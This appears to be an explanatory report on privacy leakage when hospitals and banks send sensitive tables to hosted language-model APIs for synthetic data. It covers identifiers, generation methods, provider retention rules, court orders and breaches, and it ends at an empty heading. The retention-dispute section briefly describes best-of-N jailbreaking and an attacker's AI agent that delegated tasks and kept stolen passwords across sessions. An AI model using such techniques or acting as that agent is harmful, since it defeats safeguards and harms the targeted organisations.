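# Privacy leakage when sensitive tables are sent to closed-source language-model APIs to generate synthetic data

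## How a table goes into a hosted model and comes back as synthetic rows

Synthetic tabular data are artificial rows that imitate a real table. Hospitals, banks and research groups make them to enlarge a table that is too small to train a predictive model on, or to share in place of a table that is legally restricted or confidential. One way to make them is to paste real rows into the prompt of a large language model, a program that continues text, and ask for similar rows. Many of the strongest models run only on machines owned by their developer or a cloud partner. Customers use such a model through a closed-source API, a paid interface for sending and receiving text, while the company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its replies) secret.

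People whose records are in the table can lose privacy at two points. First, the hospital or bank sends their rows to an outside company. Then the model returns synthetic rows that may resemble theirs closely enough to reveal information about them to whoever receives the synthetic table.

### Records and identifiers

A record is one row of a table, and in medical and financial tables it usually describes one person. As an invented example, a hospital's registry covers 64 patients with a rare disease, 12 of whom have died. Its five columns are age, postcode district, date of hospital admission, a laboratory value and the outcome. The hospital has already deleted names and patient numbers.

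Those deleted columns held direct identifiers. Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, define a direct identifier as an attribute that identifies a person on its own in a given setting. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other variables. Age, postcode district and admission date are quasi-identifiers. Few of the many people aged 71 live in TR19, a rural postcode district in the far west of Cornwall, and perhaps only one of them entered hospital on 2 November 2025. A neighbour who remembers the ambulance could find that person's row. Garfinkel and colleagues note that shifting a location by 100 metres may hide someone in a city, while a rural area may need a shift of five kilometres or more.

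The laboratory value and the outcome are sensitive attributes, which the neighbour would learn after finding the row. A sensitive attribute can also help identify someone, since a test result with a decimal place will match the same result in any other file that holds it. Someone has to decide which columns count as quasi-identifiers, and Garfinkel and colleagues warn that this decision can miss variables that become identifying once another dataset appears. In a rare-disease registry, being in the table is sensitive too, because everyone in it has the disease. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK data-protection regulator (the ICO), names singling out and linkability as the key indicators of whether a person is identifiable, and the TR19 row can be both singled out and linked.

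Garfinkel and colleagues describe synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that share some of the seed's statistical characteristics. They call a table partially synthetic if the publisher has replaced only some of its contents, and fully synthetic if its rows have no one-to-one match with the original rows. A language model that generates new patient records is meant to produce a fully synthetic table. Being fully synthetic does not guarantee privacy. To guarantee it, the publisher needs a formal technique such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change the output.

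### From rows to a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, so a table must first be turned into text. Researchers call this step serialisation. One style writes each row as a sentence, such as "age is 71, postcode district is TR19". The other gives the column names once at the top and separates the values in each row with commas, as in a spreadsheet export. This second style uses fewer tokens, so more rows fit into a prompt of the same size. Kim, Kim and Choo (2024), in *EPIC*, needed about 1,830 tokens to put twenty rows of an income table into a prompt as sentences and about 1,020 as comma-separated values.

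Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, used the comma-separated style to generate rows from 35 public tables, and they published their prompt. Adapted to the registry, with different wording and invented values, a prompt on their design looks like this:

```
You produce synthetic tables. Imitate the patterns in the
rows below, and make the new rows varied.

Dataset: rare_disease_registry
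Columns: age, postcode_district, admission_date, lab_value, outcome
Summary: age mean 49.3, range 6 to 83
         lab_value mean 301.7, range 88.0 to 611.5
         outcome survived 52, died 12

Rows:
34,LS6,2025-03-14,212.4,survived
71,TR19,2025-11-02,487.9,died
(30 more rows)

Write 32 new rows. The last column is the target.
Reply in JSON with nothing else.
```

JSON is a plain-text format that a program can read back into a table. Byun and colleagues split each table into batches of up to 32 rows and put every row into a prompt, so the registry would need two batches. If a reply was malformed or had the wrong number of rows, their code retried up to five times, and each retry could send the same patients' rows again. The method failed on very wide tables, with five of the 35 tables exceeding the token limits for one of the two language models they tested.

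The prompt contains the dataset's name and summary lines as well as the rows. Anyone who reads the name knows that each person listed has the disease, and the summary lines describe all 64 patients even when the prompt includes rows for only 32.

The reply might include a row such as 68, TR18, 2025-10-21, 455.2, died. Nobody can tell from the row alone whether it describes a plausible invented person or the 71-year-old from TR19 with every value changed slightly.

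### In-context generation, fine-tuning and local generators

Showing real rows in the prompt and asking for new ones is in-context generation. It relies on in-context learning, which *PriTabICL* (2026) defines as performing a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no update to the model's parameters. The model writes a row one token at a time. The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives the probability of a row as a product of next-token probabilities. With the prompt *c* written in, that is

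$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where *w₁* to *w_T* are the tokens of the new row. Everything in *c* bears on every token, including the exact digits of each real patient. This is how the model picks up the table's patterns, and it is also how a real value can reappear in a synthetic row.

Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on the real table, which changes the weights, so the rows need not be in the prompt afterwards. The standard example is GReaT, which Borisov and colleagues published in 2023. *On The Role of Prompt Construction In Enhancing Efficacy and Efficiency* (2024) describes how GReaT turns each row into a sentence and trains a language model on these sentences to predict the next token. GReaT also shuffles the columns, since their order in a table carries no meaning. Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, and Swanberg,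 McKenna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* that many leading models are proprietary and their weights confidential. A hospital can fine-tune a model itself if it can download the weights. Otherwise, it needs the provider to offer fine-tuning, and the training table goes to the provider.

Fine-tuning can also take in more data than in-context generation. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, compared the two on two open-weight models with seven billion parameters each. In-context generation used at most 100 example rows, while fine-tuning used a tenth of each table, which was between 1,116 and 129,668 rows. They scored each column by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between real and synthetic frequencies, which runs from 0 when the frequencies are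 identical to 1 when the columns share no values. For one of the models, ten example rows reduced the average distance on numerical columns from 0.44–0.55 to 0.18–0.22. Columns with many categories hardly improved. An occupation column with 494 possible values still had a distance of at least 0.83 after 100 examples. Fine-tuning the same model cut the average distance on categorical columns to between a quarter and a sixth of the in-context figure. Larger hosted models may do better, but a prompt for the registry faces the same difficulty with postcode districts, which take many values across only 64 patients.

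Generators that run on the hospital's own computers are older than either use of language models, and four kinds recur in the comparisons:

- CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one that writes fake rows and one that tries to tell them from real rows.
- TVAE learns to compress rows into short numerical codes and to rebuild rows from codes, then draws new codes.
- Diffusion models such as TabDDPM and TabDiff learn to clean up rows that have had noise added, then start from pure noise.
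- SMOTE trains no network; it takes a real row and one of its nearest neighbours and places a new row between them.

### Why small tables go to hosted models

Sixty-four rows are very few for a neural network that learns a table from scratch. According to Byun and colleagues, GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models reach their advertised quality only with thousands of rows. With fewer than 500, they tend to overfit, producing near-duplicates of the real rows and little variety. A language model already has general knowledge from its training text, including text about age, blood tests and hospital deaths, before it is given any patient records.

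*Curated LLM* (Seedat, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) presents CLLM, an early method that builds on that advantage for tables of under 100 rows. The prompt contains background on the dataset and its columns, the real rows as examples, and an instruction to produce realistic and varied rows without copying the examples. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes the new rows. A small classifier trained on the real rows then helps discard synthetic rows whose labels look wrong.

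One of their tests trained classifiers to predict death among Covid patients in Brazil. Classifiers trained on 20 real patients scored 68.5, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on filtered rows from GPT-4 raised the score to 73.9, close to the 74.4 from a large set of real patients. Filtered CTGAN rows gave 63.7. GPT-4's lead shrank as the real table grew, and at 200 rows a filtered diffusion model came within 0.2 points of it. On the Adult census data, classifiers trained on GPT-4's unfiltered rows did about as well as guessing.

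A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for privacy because it shows that real rows improve the result, which gives users a reason to send as many as will fit. The Covid score was 70.2 with one real row in the prompt, when GPT-4 had to rely on its general knowledge. It rose to 73.9 with 20 rows and 74.7 with 100. Users can also send no real rows, as Swanberg and colleagues did when they had Google's Gemini write records from column names and data types alone.

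EPIC, the method of Kim and colleagues, deals with unbalanced tables, in which the outcome of interest is rare. Each prompt holds equal numbers of examples from each outcome, in labelled groups, and ends with a header line that the model continues. If many columns share the same values, such as true and false, EPIC replaces the category labels with random strings so that the model can tell the columns apart. This hides the labels from a casual reader, but EPIC still sends ages and laboratory values unchanged. On a table of travel customers, adding 1,000 rows from GPT-3.5 raised the share of minority cases that classifiers correctly identified from 57% to 78%, but lowered the share for majority cases from 85% to 78%.

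EPIC draws a new random sample of real rows for every call, so over many calls the model receives most of the table. On an income table, prompts with 20 examples yielded about 10.5 synthetic rows each. At that rate, the registry's owner would need about 95 calls to get 1,000 rows. Ten of the 20 examples in each call would come from the 12 patients who died and ten from the 52 who survived. Balancing the classes this way helps the classifier most where data are scarce, but it would send the row of each patient who died out of the hospital about 79 times, and each survivor's about 18 times.

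### Two exposures

Provider exposure is what the company running the model, or anyone who gains access to its systems, can learn from the rows in the prompt. It occurs when the hospital sends the request, regardless of what the model returns, and even if the hospital discards the reply. How long the provider keeps the rows depends on its retention terms.

Output exposure is what someone who sees only the synthetic table can learn about the real rows used to generate it. It depends on what the model wrote and who receives the table. Researchers estimate it by running attacks on the synthetic table, for instance by trying to guess whether a given person's record was among the real rows.

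| | Who observes | What they see | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider exposure | The company that runs the model, and anyone who gains access to its systems | The real rows, the dataset's name, the summary statistics and the reply | Staff, an intruder or a court could read the row of the 71-year-old from TR19 exactly as the hospital sent it |
| Output exposure | A colleague, a research partner or the public, with only the synthetic table and whatever they already know | The synthetic rows | A synthetic row could repeat or closely follow a real one, or could show that a known person was in the registry |

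Either exposure can occur without the other. SMOTE sends no data to an outside party, but it places each new row between two real patients' records, so someone who receives its output may be able to approximate those records closely. A hosted model could generate 1,000 rows that resemble no real patient, but its operator would still have received the registry. The usual privacy scores for synthetic data measure only the exposure from the generated rows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, observe that such scores do not capture the exposure from sending raw records to a language model. Guo and Chen (2024), in *Generative AI for Synthetic Data Generation*, had already listed uploading data to language-model APIs as a privacy concern.

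The remedies are also separate. Seedat and colleagues sent de-identified rows from four medical datasets, which researchers may use only with authorisation, to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Their agreement ruled out human review and storage of the medical data. This limits what the provider can do with the rows but doesn't affect how closely GPT-4's output follows a particular patient's data.

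A hospital that uses an open-weight model still exposes its data to a provider unless it runs the model itself. Byun and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.3 70B, which anyone can download from Meta, but they ran it through the API of Groq, a company that hosts models on its own hardware. A hospital that did the same would be sending its 64 patients' records to Groq.

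## What providers store, and for how long

After the model replies, the registry's rows may stay on the provider's machines for seconds or for years, depending on the provider, the model, the account and the kind of request. Retention rules changed several times in 2026.

### Three separate promises

A provider may promise not to train its models on a customer's rows, not to store them, or not to let its staff read them. It can keep any one of these promises without keeping the others, though buyers often assume that one implies all three. For example, it could store the row of the 71-year-old from TR19 for a month without training on it, or scan that row automatically without any employee seeing it.

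Providers usually promise business customers by default that they won't train on their data. OpenAI states in its guide to API data that since 1 March 2023 it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in. Anthropic commits in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without express permission. Neither promise limits how long the company keeps the rows, and both apply only if nobody at the hospital has opted in, which whoever runs the account can check.

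OpenAI stores data in two forms, abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs can hold prompts, replies and information derived from them, such as the output of automated misuse detectors. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Application state is data a feature needs to store to work, such as an uploaded file. Customers can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR), both of which keep prompts and replies out of the logs. ZDR also switches off some application state, which Modified Abuse Monitoring does not affect.

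OpenAI tells ZDR customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its personnel cannot review their content. Customers without ZDR get no equivalent assurance. The word "personnel" also leaves out contractors. According to its list of sub-processors, OpenAI shares flagged content with an outside review platform, which keeps samples during the review. That passage deals with custom versions of ChatGPT and may not apply to the API, but a hospital could reasonably ask about it.

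### The registry's routes through OpenAI

Generating 1,000 synthetic patients with EPIC would send the provider about 1,900 copies of real rows in about 95 calls. What the provider keeps afterwards depends on how the hospital submits the rows. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has a separate, stricter rule for its most capable models, the "Covered Models".

| Route | What the provider keeps without ZDR | Does ZDR cover it? |
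|---|---|---|
| OpenAI chat completions | Log for up to 30 days; prompt cache for up to 24 hours | Yes, but the cache can remain |
| OpenAI Responses API | The same, plus response data for at least 30 days by default | Yes, but the cache can remain |
| OpenAI batches | Log for up to 30 days; job data until the customer deletes them | No |
| OpenAI files | Log for up to 30 days; the file until the customer deletes it or it expires | No |
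| OpenAI fine-tuning | Log for up to 30 days; job data until the customer deletes them | No |
| Anthropic Messages API | Prompts and replies for up to 30 days | Yes, except for Covered Models |
| Anthropic batches | Job data for 29 days | No |
| Anthropic files | The file until the customer deletes it or it expires | No |

Chat completions is OpenAI's older interface, in which each call sends a prompt and gets a reply. The newer Responses API does the same job but stores more. OpenAI keeps its response data for at least 30 days unless the request sets an option called `store` to false, though OpenAI's summary table lists no application state for this API, "see below for exceptions". A script that omits the option therefore creates a second stored copy alongside the log. ZDR forces the option to false, but Modified Abuse Monitoring does not. A hospital with only Modified Abuse Monitoring would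 keep its data out of the logs, but OpenAI would still store the responses for at least 30 days by default.

The batch route suits 95 similar calls. The hospital would upload all the prompts in one file, and OpenAI would return a file of replies. Neither batches nor files are eligible for ZDR, so turning it on doesn't change what they store. The 1,900 rows would stay in a single file on OpenAI's servers until someone at the hospital deleted it or it reached an expiry date set at upload. Setting that date is simple, but a script's author can easily forget to do it.

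Fine-tuning leaves the training file and the job's data behind on the same terms. Deleting the file does not undo the training.

OpenAI lets approved customers choose a region for their data. It offers both storage and processing for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but only storage for the United Kingdom. A British hospital's stored copy would stay in Britain, but OpenAI might process the rows, and temporarily store them, somewhere else. Customers who choose any region outside the United States need approval for one of the controls on abuse monitoring.

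### Anthropic's default period and its Covered Models

Anthropic's documents differ slightly on how long it keeps an ordinary request to the Messages API, its main interface. In the June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. In its November 2026 developer guide, Anthropic states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. Some secondary accounts give seven days, a figure that appears in neither document. Anthropic's control panel labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A hospital should plan for 30 days because that is the only deadline Anthropic states, though it may well delete the rows sooner or never write them to disk.

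If an automated system flags a request as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompt and reply for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The two-year rule still applies under ZDR. Anthropic also keeps safety classifier results for ZDR customers, though not the text of ordinary requests. A rare-disease registry seems unlikely to trigger a flag, but a table about poisonings or dangerous pathogens might, because the classifiers look for attempts to develop biological weapons, among other things.

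Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, and its zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement does not cover them. A ZDR customer can still submit a batch, and Anthropic treats this as a choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. Its separate configuration for American health data returns an error when a customer tries to use a batch, but a British hospital with ordinary ZDR would get no such warning.

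The 30-day rule for the strongest models is firmer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of late November 2026: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. On every platform that offers these models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. A ZDR customer can use these models by turning on retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of the account, and keeping ZDR in the others. But ZDR is then unavailable for everything in that workspace. If the hospital's programmers set up such a workspace to use Fable, and an analyst borrows their access key for the registry, Anthropic will retain the patients' rows even if the analyst picks an older model.

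Reports also differ on whether anyone may use Fable with ZDR. Eligible customers can currently use ZDR with all three Fable models for their own internal business applications, as a temporary measure before they move to a newer arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts these customers, and others can apply. The offer excludes Mythos, and Anthropic may modify or withdraw it. Making synthetic rows for a hospital's own analysts fits "internal business applications" more easily than making a table to publish.

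### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google's data terms for the Gemini API depend mainly on whether the user pays. Under the 2025 terms, Google could use prompts and replies from the unpaid service to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. It told users not to submit sensitive, confidential or personal information there. Google promised not to use prompts from the paid service to improve its products, but it still logged them for 55 days to detect misuse. Users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got the paid service's data terms even without paying. Those terms did not cover a researcher in the United States who pasted 20 patients' records into the unpaid service.

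Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure machines. Under its 2025 terms, Microsoft could not pass prompts to OpenAI or train on them without permission. It could store prompts for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and its staff could review flagged ones, unless Microsoft had exempted the customer. The exemption matches the agreement under which Seedat and colleagues sent their medical rows to GPT-4.

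Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from many developers, had the most restrictive of these defaults in 2025. Amazon promised not to store prompts and replies or pass them to the models' developers. Batch jobs on Bedrock read from and write to the customer's own storage, so they don't leave a forgotten upload with the provider, but the customer still has a file to protect.

A hospital that plans to use Fable through a cloud company cannot rely on the three companies' 2025 terms, because those terms predate Anthropic's rule for Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers must turn on retention to use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and the retained data stay with the cloud provider. On Microsoft's platform, the setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with ZDR needs a second subscription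 for Fable.

Product names can make it hard to tell which company handles the data. Amazon handles it under its own terms when Claude is used through Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it under its own policy on "Claude Platform on AWS". Google Cloud also has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. A purchasing record that lists only "Claude via Amazon" is therefore not enough to establish who holds the patients' rows.

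### Prompt caches and JSON schemas

Besides prompts and replies, providers can store the keys and values that a model computes from a prompt. These are lists of numbers for each token, which the model uses to generate every new token. A prompt cache keeps them so that the provider doesn't have to recompute them if the next request starts with the same text. A hospital that sends the same 32 rows ten times, asking for more synthetic patients each time, would benefit from a prompt cache. EPIC would benefit less because its examples change with every call.

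OpenAI may keep encrypted keys and values on the machines that run its models for up to 24 hours, including for ZDR customers. The cache-lifetime setting on its newer models controls the minimum time, not the 24-hour maximum. Anthropic holds the keys and values and cryptographic hashes in memory, and deletes them soon after the cache expires. Anthropic does not store the text itself, so it counts caching as fully compatible with ZDR. However, the model works from the cached keys and values in place of the text, so they must contain whatever it uses from each patient's row, down to the digits of a laboratory value.

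A JSON schema creates a different difficulty, and people who generate tables are especially likely to run into it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a more reliable way to get JSON than asking for it in the prompt, called structured outputs. The customer submits a schema, a formal description of the columns and the values each may take, and the provider prevents the model from writing anything that breaks it. For the registry, the natural way to stop the model from inventing postcodes is to list the real ones:

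```
"postcode_district": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["LS6", "TR19", "..."]
}
```

The list after `enum` now shows where the patients live. Combined with the name `rare_disease_registry`, it reveals that someone in TR19 has the disease. An analyst who did the same with admission dates would submit the dates of real admissions.

Anthropic turns each schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next, and caches it separately from the conversation for up to 24 hours after its last use, so each call in a long job extends the storage period. Anthropic warns that cached schemas do not get the protections it gives to patients' data in prompts, and tells customers to keep such data out of column names, `enum` lists, fixed values and text patterns. OpenAI classes the schema as "system data", along with billing records and usage statistics. Its regional storage rules do not apply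 to system data, so the list of postcodes could leave the region the hospital chose. OpenAI defines ZDR in terms of customer content, so ZDR probably does not cover the schema either.

Providers keep schemas because preparing the grammar takes work and many requests reuse it. The weaker protection makes sense for most customers, whose schemas describe a form and contain nothing about the people who fill it in. But a schema made from a table of patients can contain information about them. The hospital can avoid this by declaring the postcode column as plain text and discarding invalid postcodes on its own computers, or by listing every postcode district in the country.

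### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave trust and safety as the reason. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analyst firm's assessment from that month, pointed out to customers that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements.

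Anthropic argues that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A detector that checks each request once and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of many small tasks that look harmless separately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an attacker targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

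Exempting a trusted customer from the rule, such as a hospital that only wants synthetic patients, would leave its account unmonitored. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and anyone who steals the hospital's access key will look like the hospital. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt it commercially, "especially if competitors do not follow".

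OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to find patterns across related requests while preserving ZDR. Its head of product policy gave reporters the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* objected that nobody outside the company could check its central claim until OpenAI published the technical details, which it promised for September.

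Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the company's claim that the protections could match those of ZDR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits the design to consultations with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators count as globally important. Their objections were mostly practical. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports or legally privileged documents, and would exclude an Anthropic reviewer. The hospital's patients have a similar complaint if its ethics board approved sending their records out for a few seconds of processing, because that approval does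 not cover a month of storage.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic and send any alerts to the customer's staff. The customer must enable its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review separately, so a hospital that signs up without enabling all three would not get the full protection. The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

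OpenAI began a phased rollout of its system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's public beta covers its own platform, Amazon and Google Cloud, with Microsoft to come. Pogorelec adds that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data have moved to the customer's storage.

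The customers mostly won the argument over who should hold the data. Anthropic had good reasons for wanting records that span many requests, but those reasons did not require the provider to store the records, and Anthropic accepted this within three months. The case for keeping them for 30 days is weaker, because Anthropic argues that detection needs "a meaningful period of time" without showing what a shorter window would miss. Neither company's announcement gives detection rates for the old or new design.

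### "We have ZDR, so nothing is kept"

A colleague who wants the registry approved for use with a hosted model may say this to a hospital's data-protection officer. The claim depends on several assumptions, and each can be false independently of the others.

The colleague assumes that ZDR applies to the account that sends the rows. Anthropic grants it to one organisation at a time, and a second organisation under the same account has to request it separately. At OpenAI, an administrator can switch it off for a single project. ZDR never covers consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's web console, where an analyst might paste in a few real patients' records to test the prompt before the full run. If the hospital buys synthetic data from a vendor that uses one of these models, the vendor's own storage matters too.

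The model must also be eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), and Fable usually isn't. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after notifying those customers in writing. Under one arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may then store requests that its classifiers flag and have people review them. Under another, it keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. An earlier ZDR approval therefore doesn't prove that ZDR still applies to a later job.

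The assumption that the provider stores nothing is most likely to fail in practice because of the API route used. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover the batch and file routes, which are built for bulk jobs such as generating a thousand rows.

Even on an eligible route, providers can store some data. The cached keys and values can remain for up to a day after the reply, the schema may remain as long, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results. Exceptions for flagged content and legal duties apply under any arrangement, and a court order can extend storage further. OpenAI's best-known exception, for images that may show child sexual abuse, does not apply to a table of text.

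The newer safety systems can also store a copy with the hospital itself. Convective describes how Private Safety Processing encrypts some prompts and replies and writes them to the customer's storage for 30 days. It selects those that a classifier has flagged, plus a sample of others, so a harmless request for synthetic patients could be included. The hospital must not delete these records early. They are far less exposed there than in a provider's log, but they are still copies of patients' rows, so the hospital has to include them when it lists where the registry is stored.

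The colleague could defend the narrower claim that, for this model, account and interface, the provider has agreed not to store the text of prompts and replies after answering, unless it flags them or the law requires it to keep them. To make that claim, the hospital needs to know which interface the script calls and which workspace its access key belongs to, and the analyst who wrote the script may be the only person who knows.

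## How stored or transmitted rows can reach others

A provider that stores a sensitive table for 30 days does not disclose it to outsiders just by keeping it, but others can obtain the copy if a court orders its release, an intruder or a mistake exposes it, or a new owner buys the company. Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces all of these risks because the provider stores less data. It does little to protect against a service that relays the API call to the provider, or against someone who times the provider's replies or monitors its encrypted traffic.

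### Court orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's logs to look for copied articles in its models' output. Nearly all of those logs came from people with no connection to the dispute.

In January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI keep everything. The publishers asked again in May, and a day later Wang (2025), the magistrate judge handling the evidence, told OpenAI in *Order* to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI (2025) objected in June and confirmed that it was now keeping text prompts and replies from both consumer ChatGPT and the API. Wang had cited the risk that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete their conversations afterwards. OpenAI argued that this reasoning did not apply to API customers, because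 they cannot delete individual log entries, but Wang kept the API under the order.

If a hospital had sent patients' rows through the API on 1 June 2025 on ordinary terms, it would have expected OpenAI to delete the log by 1 July. But OpenAI had to keep such logs for a lawsuit brought by The New York Times. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions, which included API requests sent through zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints. OpenAI had never stored those prompts, so it had nothing to preserve. A ZDR customer who had uploaded the rows as a batch file could not have relied on this exception.

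The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI no longer had to hold requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it had to keep the other data it had already set aside. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, most of them news sites. In October, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and was open only to a small, audited legal and security team. The data probably starts in April because OpenAI's 30-day log still held the previous month's requests on 13 May. OpenAI could therefore have deleted a British hospital's June rows that autumn, but it still had to keep rows from an American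 hospital.

OpenAI had to give the publishers ChatGPT conversations, but not that API data. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, then tried to limit it to conversations that matched a search for the publishers' work. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang ordered the full sample in November 2025 and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Both judges relied on the reduced number, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that limited how the lawyers could use the data. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with no API data. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 78 million logs and 10 million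 logs, in a ruling quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

The same safeguards might do little to protect the 71-year-old from TR19. The registry contains no names to strip out, so a redaction tool would have to recognise the quasi-identifiers instead. OpenAI's tool may have been aggressive enough to remove them. The News Plaintiffs (2026) said in a later motion for sanctions that the tool made over 19 billion redactions in the 20 million conversations, an average of nearly a thousand in each. But Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. Lawyers who need to read the data will push for lighter redaction, which could leave a table of ages and dates intact.

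Stein also gave weight to ChatGPT users having shared their conversations voluntarily. A judge might protect patients in a registry more strongly because the hospital sent their rows without the patients choosing to share them, but Stein had no reason to decide that question.

In the same motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs and that, soon after the Times sued, it searched those logs for the examples of copying in the complaint. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson called the motion's allegations "blatantly false". If the publishers are right, routine deletion had already put most old API rows beyond a court's reach, which protects patients. But rows still in the logs would have been searchable by content, such as a postcode district or a rare diagnosis.

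At least one other provider has faced such a demand. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million user conversations in another case.

### Break-ins and mistakes

A security incident exposes whatever data the affected system held. News reports often call both leaked prompts and leaked customer lists "data breaches", though the two have very different consequences for patients.

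The clearest case of exposed prompts involved DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories in plain text and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem. Outsiders do not know whether anyone else copied the data before it was closed.

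In March 2023, a bug in caching software used by ChatGPT caused a smaller exposure at OpenAI. It let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, the first message of a new one. It may also have revealed names, email addresses and partial card details for 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. If an analyst had pasted a registry into ChatGPT as an opening message, the bug could in principle have shown it to a stranger. The API was a separate product, so the incident is weak evidence about the risk to rows sent through it.

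Other incidents leaked only account details. In January 2024 Anthropic told customers that a contractor had mistakenly emailed a file of customer names and credit balances to an outsider. In November 2025 an attacker copied API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its API website. OpenAI reported that the attacker had not obtained prompts, replies, passwords or API keys.

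A thief with the Mixpanel data could have learned who at the hospital used the API and how to reach them, though nothing directly about patients. The thief could then send a convincing email to trick the analyst into giving up an access key, and use the key to look for files left on the provider's servers, such as the forgotten batch file with 1,900 copies of real rows. The hospital can prevent this by deleting each upload as soon as the job ends, and limit the damage further by giving each project its own key.

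### Services that relay the call

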